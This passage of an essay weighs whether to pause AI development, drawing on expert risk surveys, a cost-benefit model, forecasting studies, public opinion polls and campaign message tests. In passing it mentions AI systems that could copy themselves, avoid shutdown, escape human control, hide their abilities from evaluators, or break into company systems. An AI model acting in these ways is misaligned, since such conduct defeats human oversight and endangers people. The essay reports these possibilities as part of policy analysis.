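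Supporters of a pause appeal to expert opinion too. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, says that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". That overstates the survey result, because the questions covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and the median answer to some of them was 5%. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Senator Bernie Sanders cites the concern of "some of the world's leading scientists". But many false alarms have had the support of a few distinguished scientists, so such concern alone doesn't show that a pause is worthwhile.

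### When would a pause be worth its cost?

Let p be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if nobody pauses, r the share of that risk that a pause would remove, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the loss from pausing. A pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by p × r and is worthwhile if p × r × L is greater than C.

For example, let L be the deaths of all 8 billion people alive today. If p is 5% and a pause would remove half the risk, the chance of catastrophe falls by 2.5 percentage points, which saves 200 million lives on average. The pause is then worthwhile if its downsides are less bad than the loss of 200 million lives. The table shows the largest acceptable downsides for other values.

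| Chance of catastrophe (p) | If a pause removes 10% of the risk | If a pause removes 50% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 million lives | 20 million lives |
| 5% | 40 million lives | 200 million lives |
| 25% | 200 million lives | 1 billion lives |

The first value of p is close to the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, the second is the median on most of ESPAI's questions, and the third is the median among the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026. Someone who thinks the risk is 25% but expects a pause to remove only a tenth of it should accept the same cost as someone who thinks the risk is 5% and expects a pause to remove half. They could reasonably vote for the same pause even though their estimates of the risk differ fivefold. The researcher surveys measured only p, although r and C matter just as much.

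This calculation leaves out future generations. Including them would make L so large that even a tiny p could justify almost any cost, which is a good reason to be suspicious of arguments that depend on including them.

### What would a pause cost, and would it work?

One possible downside of a pause is lost medical progress, such as the vaccines that Persuasion warns a ban could block. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, also writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that humanity could gain immensely from AI, including in health, if people can both control it and coordinate with each other.

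About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one in ten of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. A one-year pause would still be worthwhile in all of the table's six cases except the one where p is 0.5% and the pause removes a tenth of the risk. A five-year pause would mean 30 million more deaths and would be worthwhile in all but the two cases where p is 0.5%. If AI would prevent only one death in a hundred, even the five-year pause would be worthwhile in all six cases. Nobody knows what share of deaths AI would prevent, and doctors could keep using existing models during a pause, which would reduce the loss.

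A pause could also slow economic growth and endanger political freedom. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* warns that frightened democracies may adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms. Yann LeCun told TVW that he considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. A badly designed pause could increase that danger by leaving a few companies or officials in charge.

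The other main worry is that a rival would gain a lead. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed pacing AI development in both the United States and China. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* reports that President Trump immediately rejected the idea because America might lose its lead. A rival's lead could be harmful in itself if it brought military or economic power, and it could also reduce r or even make it negative.

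Suppose that without a pause, fairly careful companies would build superintelligence first, with a 5% chance of catastrophe. If they pause and use the time well, they can reduce that to 2%, but there is a 40% chance that a less careful rival builds it first, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. The total risk with a pause is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2%, or 5.2%, which is slightly worse than no pause. If a treaty with inspections cuts the rival's chance of doing so to 10%, the total falls to 2.8%, which is 44% lower than with no pause. The same estimate of the danger can therefore count against a pause by one country and in favour of an international one.

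Hooker thinks a slowdown would be largely "cosmetic", because very capable models are already in wide use. This is a good objection if the aim is to stop criminals from misusing those models, but a pause is meant to prevent the development of more powerful ones. A better reason to expect a low r is that companies might resume where they left off. A pause does little good unless people learn something about safety in the meantime.

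### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count past house fires, and an engineer can use tested physics to predict whether a bridge will hold. Neither method works for extinction by AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgement. Writing that judgement as a percentage makes it look more precise than it is.

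Detailed scenarios don't necessarily solve the problem. According to an article in Breakthrough Journal, a 2025 study by the think tank RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to kill everyone. The article asks why an AI that could take over that much industry unnoticed couldn't also make more warheads. The study's conclusions seem to depend heavily on which assumptions the analysts happened to make.

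This is a strong objection to treating 5% as a measurement. But a government that rejects a pause is also guessing, because it assumes that the expected benefit is smaller than the harm. We can instead ask how high p must be for a pause to break even, which requires less precise estimates. For the five-year pause that results in 30 million deaths, p must be 0.75% if the pause removes half the risk and 3.75% if it removes a tenth. ESPAI's median of 5% is above both thresholds, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is below both. A government therefore has to decide which group to believe, which is hard because the estimates are unreliable, but it doesn't need to know whether the risk is 5% or 7%. This uncertainty favours measures that do little harm, such as outside testing, and would be worthwhile even if the superforecasters were right.

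Waiting for better evidence may not help. Irving (2026) argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that the answers will come too late. If so, deciding to wait for them means going ahead with AI development. But someone could say the same about any frightening new technology, so this argument supports a pause only if there is already some reason to think the danger is substantial.

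Another objection is that machine learning researchers are the wrong experts because, as Philip Ball suggests in *Prospect*, the people who build a technology don't necessarily understand its dangers best. Katja Grace's team partly agrees, warning in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents may know too little about the non-technical factors that will shape AI.

Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take part in ESPAI, objected to questions in which respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. He told Scientific American that not every researcher accepts this. Someone who answered 5% on that assumption, but thought there was only an even chance of such machines ever existing, would put the risk from them at 2.5%. But this affects only the general question. The three questions about extinction or disempowerment did not include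 that assumption, and their medians were as high or higher.

If machine learning researchers are the wrong people to ask, their lack of consensus is weak evidence too. An opponent of a pause can't consistently cite the researchers' disagreement and also dismiss them as unqualified. The researchers also have no special knowledge of r or C. People who have verified arms control treaties probably know more about whether a pause would hold, and doctors and economists know more about what we would lose by pausing.

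### Why did discussion hardly change anyone's mind?

Experts might agree more if they spent longer listening to each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts in relevant fields who were concerned about AI. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

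Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover for at least a million years. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants between the start and the end.

Some of that small change came from outside the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk. Those three estimates therefore allowed for some government action. If ESPAI's respondents also assumed that governments would act, their answers are too low to use as p, which should be the risk if nobody pauses.

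Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Both groups also thought it likely that by 2100 AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of the kinds of thinking that matter to the economy. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But they disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

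Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to different starting assumptions. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants began from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. One of the most useful questions the groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them. AI agents have now broken into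 real companies' systems, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

The participants' estimates don't represent experts in general, because the institute chose people who disagreed and found the concerned group through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement. The exercise is still good evidence that more discussion won't quickly produce a consensus. In both groups, one of the best predictors of whether people changed their minds was whether their peers did, so some experts may be waiting for each other.

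One sceptic said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy, because both are "too damn high". This is true of policies that do little harm. The sceptic was imagining the death of 60% of humanity, or about 4.8 billion people. If a pause halved the risk, it would save up to 24 million lives in expectation at 1% and 600 million at 25%. A pause that caused 10 million deaths would be justified either way, but one that caused 100 million would be justified only at 25%. The median sceptic's estimate was 0.12%, far below 1%. At that level, even halving extinction risk would save only about 5 million lives in expectation, slightly fewer than the 6 million that a one-year delay might take.

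### How fast do researchers want AI to develop?

Researchers' views on how fast AI should develop are more relevant to a pause than their estimates of the danger, because anyone answering a question about speed has to consider the benefits too. None of the three larger surveys asked about a pause, but all asked about speed. The figures for University College London come from Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

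| Survey | In favour of speed | In between | Against speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | 39% prefer faster progress | 27% prefer the current speed | 35% prefer slower progress |
| Field | 23% want AGI as fast as possible | 28% want it soon, but not as fast as possible | 49% want it "eventually, but not soon" (42%) or never (7%) |
| University College London, 2024 | 29% want AI developed as quickly as possible | About 30% are neutral or gave no opinion | About 40% disagree |

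Opposition to fast AI progress is weakest in ESPAI, where only 5% preferred "much slower" progress, the closest option to a pause. Field found more caution, perhaps because he asked only about AGI, which he defined as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. The University College London question is the least useful for measuring support for a slowdown, because someone happy with the current pace could also disagree that AI should be developed "as quickly as possible".

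Grace's team told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they had no reason to fear that a rival would gain. Support for a slowdown by one country alone would probably have been lower.

In the same survey, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but about 65% didn't want slower progress. If the people who answered the question about pace were typical, at least 23% of researchers saw that much danger and still didn't want to slow down. They may have thought that slower progress would have too many downsides or make little difference to the risk. Some may not have considered the two questions together.

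All three surveys predate the events of 2026. In the small Cybernews survey of October 2026, about 55% of researchers wanted to slow or temporarily stop development of the most advanced systems.

### Who should have to prove their case?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, published a statement that treats the lack of scientific consensus as a reason for a pause. The text, quoted in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that more than 1,000 experts and public figures signed it, including Hinton and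 Bengio. The "prohibition" is effectively a pause, because the statement sets conditions for ending it. It applies only to superintelligence, so companies could keep developing less powerful systems.

Under the no-consensus argument, companies may go ahead until experts agree that AI is dangerous, whereas under the statement they must wait until experts agree that superintelligence is safe. Disagreement among researchers therefore counts against a pause under the no-consensus argument and in favour of one under the statement. ESPAI's median of 5% does not show that experts agree on either the danger or the safety.

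Metaverse Imagen's *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?* reports that Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, defends the second rule by pointing out that medicines, aircraft and even restaurants must meet safety standards before they reach the public. This comparison supports requiring companies to prove their products are safe, but not necessarily to wait for a scientific consensus. A drug regulator can approve a medicine after successful trials even if some scientists still object. Drug trials can also begin with a few hundred people, whereas a superintelligence that escaped human control in its first trial could endanger everyone. That makes caution more important, but it also makes safety much harder to prove.

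A few optimists could block a pause if it required consensus that AI is dangerous, just as a few pessimists could block superintelligence if it required consensus that it is safe. Blocking a pause looks more dangerous, because governments can lift a mistaken pause but nobody can reverse extinction. Still, blocking superintelligence could also do permanent harm, because people could die waiting for a treatment. Governments could make it harder for a minority to block either one by agreeing in advance on tests that would end a pause, such as whether outside evaluators can reliably detect a model that is hiding its abilities. Researchers would then have to agree on the tests, which may be easier than agreeing on the probability of extinction.

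## Do people need to fear extinction to support a pause?

People don't need to fear extinction to support a pause. When Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans in April 2023, 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, but only 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. Even if all of that 22% wanted the pause, they would make up less than half of its supporters. Fear of extinction does seem to make people more likely to support a pause, but support also depends heavily on the alternatives a pollster offers.

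### How many people want AI to pause or slow down?

In September 2026 alone, support for some kind of halt ranged from 30% to 68% across polls. Data for Progress found the highest support, as reported by Common Dreams, and Quinnipiac University found the lowest. The Politico poll, covered by The Blaze, falls in between. Two other polls asked only about the speed of AI development: the Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times and an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

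| Poll | Date | What respondents considered | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | A pause on some AI research | 51% | 25% |
| Data for Progress | Early September 2026 | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | Pausing AI development or continuing it | 48% | 31% |
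| Reuters/Ipsos | Ended 20 September 2026 | Whether slowing down would be good or bad | 55% | 13% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | At most 23% |
| AP-NORC | October 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast | 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Headlines about extinction probably don't explain the 68% support for a pause. Data for Progress published its results on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so most respondents had probably answered before his posts spread. Politico's respondents answered a week later, when the news was widely covering extinction, and their support for a pause was 20 points lower.

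Support for a pause doesn't seem to have grown much since 2023. In spring 2023, three versions of a YouGov question found between 58% and 61% in favour. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) lists a poll from August 2023 in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down, and one from March 2026 in which 66% of Americans agreed that it needs to slow down. The wording varies too much to detect a small change. But the share of Americans who think AI is likely to destroy humanity appears to have risen over roughly the same period. If that fear were the main reason for wanting a pause, support should have risen too.

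### How the options change the answer

Many people who accept a pause would rather have something milder. Politico's respondents could choose to pause or continue, or say they didn't know, and 48% chose to pause. Quinnipiac's respondents could also choose to slow down, and only 30% wanted to stop. If opinion was the same in both polls, about four in ten of the people who chose "slow down" would have chosen a pause without a middle option. In CBS News's September survey, Americans also wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

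The clearest evidence comes from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey in which likely voters chose between pairs of policies. They preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% preferred a ban to no regulation but didn't prefer it to standards.

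The wording probably favored the standards. The institute described them as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, so a ban would have added little. Someone who doubts that standards could achieve this might have chosen differently if the institute had said only that companies would try. Still, when Quinnipiac asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, 86% said yes.

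In the same June survey, 82% agreed that before companies build AI that surpasses humans, they should demonstrate that people can control it. That amounts to a pause on superintelligence, although the statement doesn't use the word "pause". That share is about four times the share who chose a ban over standards, partly because the statement covers fewer systems and partly because respondents didn't have to give up another policy to agree with it.

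*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that allows a rough check on how much of such agreement is just a habit of saying yes. In the survey, 48.9% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but 71.0% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". At least 22% therefore supported slowing AI without saying it was too fast.

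The same respondents also rated the opposite statement, that they oppose such regulation. On the survey's seven-point scale, a consistent person's two answers add up to 8. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of 4.90 for supporting regulation and 3.40 for opposing it, which add up to 8.30. That is only slightly above 8, so a tendency to agree with any statement probably explains only a little of the 71%. Some of the rest may come from the 18.6% who weren't sure whether AI was moving too fast but were willing to slow it down anyway.

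### Does mentioning China reduce support?

Most people still favour caution when a pollster mentions foreign competition. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly in order to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought safe and responsible development was more important for the United States than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% thought the reverse. About eight in ten AP-NORC respondents considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

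But none of these questions was about a pause. "Careful" development sounds like it requires little sacrifice, and a person can favour it while expecting America to stay ahead. That seems to be what many respondents to the CBS survey wanted. Most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, yet they also wanted to slow down. Both are possible only if America has a long enough lead or China also slows down. CBS attributes the low support for a complete stop to the perceived need to compete and to hopes for medical and scientific discoveries.

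To measure the effect of mentioning China, a pollster could split a sample into three groups and ask the first whether America should pause, the second whether it should pause even if China doesn't, and the third whether both countries should pause. Without such an experiment, it is hard to know whether people who reject a pause are confident about AI or just worried about China.

### Why did a bill get more support than a pause?

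Data for Progress asked about the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which combines a pause on advanced AI with a ban on superintelligence. The bill did better than the pause in Politico's poll partly because fewer people were undecided, about 7% compared with 22%. Among people who took a side, 73% supported the bill and 61% supported Politico's pause, which reduces the gap from 20 points to 12.

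The content of the bill may explain some of the remaining difference. The pause would last until a new federal body had set rules for AI safety, so respondents may have seen it as a step towards regulation, which is more popular than a halt. The proposal also combines the pause with a ban on superintelligence, and someone who cared only about the ban might have accepted the pause to get it. Common Dreams doesn't give the poll's exact wording, so we can't tell how much about the bill's purpose respondents read before they answered.

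The bill also divided the parties less than Politico's pause did. The bill was supported by 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, and the pause by 58% of people who voted for the left in 2024 and 44% of those who voted for the right. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found no clear relationship between party and support for a pause. Since then President Trump has opposed a slowdown and Sanders has proposed a halt, so some people's answers may now depend on which of the two they support.

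### Is support for a pause higher than fear of extinction?

Whether support exceeds fear depends on how strong a fear we count. The table compares answers from the same respondents.

| Poll | Support for a pause | Fear | Support minus fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 51% | 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years | +29 points |
| Politico, 2026 | 48% | 37% saw a significant risk or near-certainty that AI will destroy humanity | +11 points |
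| Politico, 2026 | 48% | 63% saw at least a moderate risk | −15 points |
| Quinnipiac, 2026 | 30% | 38% were very concerned about a threat to human survival | −8 points |

Subtract the share of people who fear extinction from the share who support a pause. If the result is positive, it is the smallest possible share who support a pause without fearing extinction. In 2023, at least 29% of Americans supported a pause but didn't think extinction even moderately likely within 50 years. They made up at least 57% of the pause's supporters. If the result is negative, its size is the smallest possible share who fear extinction but don't support a pause. In the Politico poll, at least 15% of Americans saw a moderate or greater risk but didn't choose a pause.

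Comparing different polls can produce opposite answers. According to Jain, 27% of voters thought in early June 2026 that AI was likely to cause extinction. A week later, the AI Policy Institute found that 63% of likely voters preferred a temporary ban to no regulation, while 21% preferred a ban to safety standards. Support for a ban was therefore either 36 points higher than fear of extinction or 6 points lower, depending on the alternative offered.

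As with opponents of data centres, knowing how many people fear extinction and how many support a pause doesn't show how many of a pause's supporters fear extinction. The 37% in the Politico poll who saw a significant risk or worse made up 77% of a pause's supporters if they all wanted one, and none if they all thought it would fail and didn't want one. The second case is very unlikely, but only evidence about individuals can rule it out. Public First asked the same people both questions, so it could answer this by publishing how those who saw little risk responded to the question about a pause.

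Support for other restrictions also exceeds fear of extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, while about two-thirds opposed building new data centres in the United States. Many more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%), and those concerns could be reason enough to oppose construction.

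### Are people who expect extinction more likely to want a pause?

In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, people who thought extinction within 50 years was more likely were also more likely to support a pause. This held among people with similar demographics, the same level of daily worry about AI, and the same expectation of overall harm or benefit. Worry and expected harm were also each linked to support, and people who clearly expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. The perceived risk of extinction therefore seems to be one of several reasons people want a pause.

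People who expected AI to do more good than harm were again more likely to oppose a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, but belief in extinction wasn't reliably linked to support for the agency. Someone can want safety checks on a product without thinking it could kill everyone. A pause is a more drastic step than regulation, so it makes sense that belief in extinction would matter more there.

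Differences by age and sex give reason to doubt that fear of extinction explains most of the support for a pause. In the 2023 survey, older people were less likely to think that AI might cause extinction, yet the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause. Women were more sceptical than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, but men were about one and a half times as likely to oppose a pause. Older people and women must have had other reasons, such as general distrust of new technology or worry about jobs. In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, however, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, so the age pattern may have changed.

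Bullock and colleagues found a stronger link between fear of AI and support for restricting it in their mid-2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. They measured perceived risk with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. They tested how well this score predicted support for slowing AI and for three bans, including one on developing AI smarter than humans.

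Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support. People who scored one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on perceived risk were, on average, 0.59 standard deviations more supportive of bans and 0.49 more supportive of slowing AI, compared with people who had similar demographics and similar trust in government, AI companies and AI. But this doesn't show whether fear of extinction in particular predicts support, because people who feared extinction usually also feared the other harms in the score's four statements.

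The averages for the separate statements are more informative. On the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, the average was 3.86 for "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and 5.07 for harm to future generations. Support for banning smarter-than-human AI averaged 4.66. On average, the public slightly disagreed that extinction was likely and slightly supported the ban. The data are public, so another researcher could count how many people rejected the extinction statement but still supported the ban.

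People who trusted the government more were also more likely to want AI slowed or banned, while people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to want it slowed. A voter who thinks extinction is science fiction may still not want companies they distrust to set the pace of development. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

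*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared 396 American voters with 118 machine learning researchers in October 2023. Both groups chose whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely, and the voters preferred a slower pace. Both groups thought existential outcomes were much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but more damaging if they happened. The voters rated AI's risks in general as more likely and more serious than the researchers did, so their preference for a slower pace could come from concern about any of those risks. The comparison is rough because only 120 of the 8,000 researchers emailed agreed to take part.

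Extinction plays a larger role in one survey. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Of the listed reasons for not developing advanced AI, respondents gave the highest ratings to those about human extinction, people becoming weak and dependent, and concentrated power. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and respondents may not have thought of these reasons unprompted. It also asked people to rate the reasons whether or not they wanted a pause. Even so, the result suggests that many people accept extinction as a good reason for stopping once someone mentions it.

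### The 2023 open letter

The best-known call for a pause had many supporters who didn't expect extinction. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. It was aimed only at the few companies that train the largest models, not at most AI research. More than 50,000 people signed within two months, including Elon Musk, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell.

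Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied why people had signed. Their paper, *Why They're Worried*, was originally written for a spring 2023 course and became widely known through a report in *Wired*. They emailed the first 100 signatories whose addresses they could find and nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

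Most of these signatories did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about", in the words of one of them. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed the letter although he disagreed with almost every line, and he told the students that "doomsday is not upon us". Another signatory hadn't read the whole letter. The signatories' worries included misinformation, people becoming attached to chatbots, fraud, weapons and the power of a few large companies. Most mentioned job losses, and very few mentioned the environment. A few did fear extinction. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, argued that nobody should develop powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

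The study also shows that some people signed the letter without wanting what it asked for. Almost none of the signatories expected a six-month pause to happen, and several thought it was the wrong request. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. Many signed to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to be more careful. The signatories did agree that AI was developing too fast.

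Struckman and Kupiec describe their sample as exceptionally small and biased. About a quarter of the people they contacted responded. The institute had often approached early signatories personally, so they may differ from the tens of thousands who signed later. Struckman and Kupiec also don't report how many of the 37 feared extinction. The study therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all signatories did, but it shows that some experts signed the letter even though they rejected the main fear it expressed.

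### A reason for a pause and a condition for ending it

PauseAI US, the American branch of PauseAI, has a policy of welcoming anyone who wants to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems, whatever their reason. Most of its leaders mainly fear extinction, but one of them says its members include artists worried about copyright and their jobs, actors who want to protect their digital likeness, climate activists, campaigners against deepfakes, and diplomats concerned about inequality between rich and poor countries. The group argues that nobody can predict everything that could go wrong with more powerful AI, so people don't have to agree on the danger to support a pause.

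A person's reason for wanting a pause is different from the condition under which they would end it. Suppose a translator wants a pause because AI is taking her work, and a security engineer wants one because he thinks AI could escape human control. They both vote for a pause that will last until outside evaluators can reliably contain new models. Two years later the evaluators succeed. The engineer wants development to resume, but the translator is still losing work to AI and may want to keep the pause.

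People with the same fear can also want different conditions. Koppel thought no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop, but someone else who fears extinction might accept a good set of tests. The strictest conditions don't always come from people who fear extinction. Vardi, who was more concerned with present dangers, was one of three signatories who raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

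The proposals in the polls would end a pause under very different conditions. Quinnipiac's option was to stop until companies' systems "can be evaluated" for safety. Read literally, that requires a working test but doesn't require any system to pass it. The Future of Life Institute asked about a pause until advanced AI is proven safe, which might never happen. The Sanders and Casar bill would end the pause once a regulator had set its rules, even if nobody had yet shown that any system met them. The 2023 letter proposed a pause of at least six months, but it also said that companies should develop powerful systems only when they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. It didn't specify what should happen if nobody was confident after six months.

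Support for starting a pause is therefore weak evidence of how long people would keep it. A pollster could ask supporters what should end a pause: a fixed date, a new regulator, reliable safety tests, protection for workers, or nothing. If most chose safety tests, people who support a pause for many different reasons would agree on when to end it. If they split evenly among the five answers, a pause that began with 60% support could lose its majority as soon as one condition was met.

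## Should campaigners for a pause lead with extinction or with other harms?

Campaigners who want the public to sign petitions or contact politicians about AI will probably do better starting with nearer harms, such as damage to children or the environment. Extinction came last in an American and a British test of what would move people to act. But those results concern action on AI in general. People who want a pause because AI could kill everyone also have good reasons to say so openly.

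### Why nearer harms might work better

Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously but think that warning the public about it directly has failed. They blame three psychological barriers. First, people avoid reminders of their own death and become defensive when they encounter them. A title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, may therefore catch people's attention but lead them to dismiss the message. Second, people underestimate exponential growth. Most would not guess that something that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development feels unrealistic to them. Third, people engage more with information that they can connect to their own lives. Parents can more easily imagine their child confiding in a chatbot than an AI takeover, which nobody has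 lived through.

The team took these ideas from research on other subjects and concedes that it has no direct evidence they apply to AI. The first barrier also seems to imply that warnings about nuclear war should fail, yet the 1983 film *The Day After* influenced both opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That explains how the film overcame the third barrier but not the first, because a film about nuclear war reminds viewers of death whether or not they remember those cities.

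Campaigners may be able to weaken the third barrier. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), researchers at the University of Michigan had people work with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies on science funding or satellite cybersecurity. This made the risks feel closer than reading a ready-made description did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Support for the relevant policy rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, so making a risk feel close doesn't reliably win support for action. The experiments didn't cover extinction.

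Another argument for leading with nearer harms is that the AI safety movement is too small and inward-looking to get what it wants. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the field spent years talking mainly to researchers, executives and policymakers, and left the public to industry lobbyists and populist politicians. The article suggests that worries about jobs and surveillance could lead people to think about loss of control. Alex McCoy of Humans First says people feel these problems now, but this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites climate campaigners, who made climate change tangible by connecting it with local problems such as traffic pollution.

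Trippenbach and colleagues also hope that laws against nearer harms will reduce the risk of catastrophe. A teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot might lead a government to require safety tests before release, outside audits and legal liability, which would also be useful against more dangerous models. Similarly, in Britain, the campaign that followed the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen harmful posts on Instagram, contributed to the Online Safety Act, which covers much more than posts of that kind.

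The team accepts that a campaign could instead get no further than age limits for chatbots. None of the measures on the team's list is a pause, which is a bigger problem for supporters of one. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, respondents who believed in extinction risk were more likely to support a pause, but not reliably more likely to support a new regulator. A campaign that never mentions extinction may therefore build support for regulation without making a pause more likely.

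### What the message tests found

In October 2025 Trippenbach's team asked 1,063 Americans which messages would most motivate them to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. The team tested 18 messages, three each about children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 random sets of four and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk had the lowest average score, although it ranked fourth of the six topics among people aged 18 to 24.

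This method only ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't measure how many people each one would move. People may also be wrong about what would make them act. In the team's focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A British trial in March 2026 came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned arguments about AI to 3,467 adults. Cathy Rogers of the lab and two co-authors describe the results in the Truthout article *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. Of the 11 arguments, the one about environmental damage increased people's willingness to act the most. Job losses ranked much lower, and extinction came last. Willingness to act was more closely associated with anger than with fear or anxiety.

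On the lab's index, the environmental argument scored 100, the jobs argument 58 and the extinction argument 14. The lab probably set the best argument to 100 and scaled the others against it. If so, the scores don't show how large the differences were in practice. In any case, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. If the lab divided participants evenly, only about 315 people read each argument, so the order of arguments with similar scores could be due to chance. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention.

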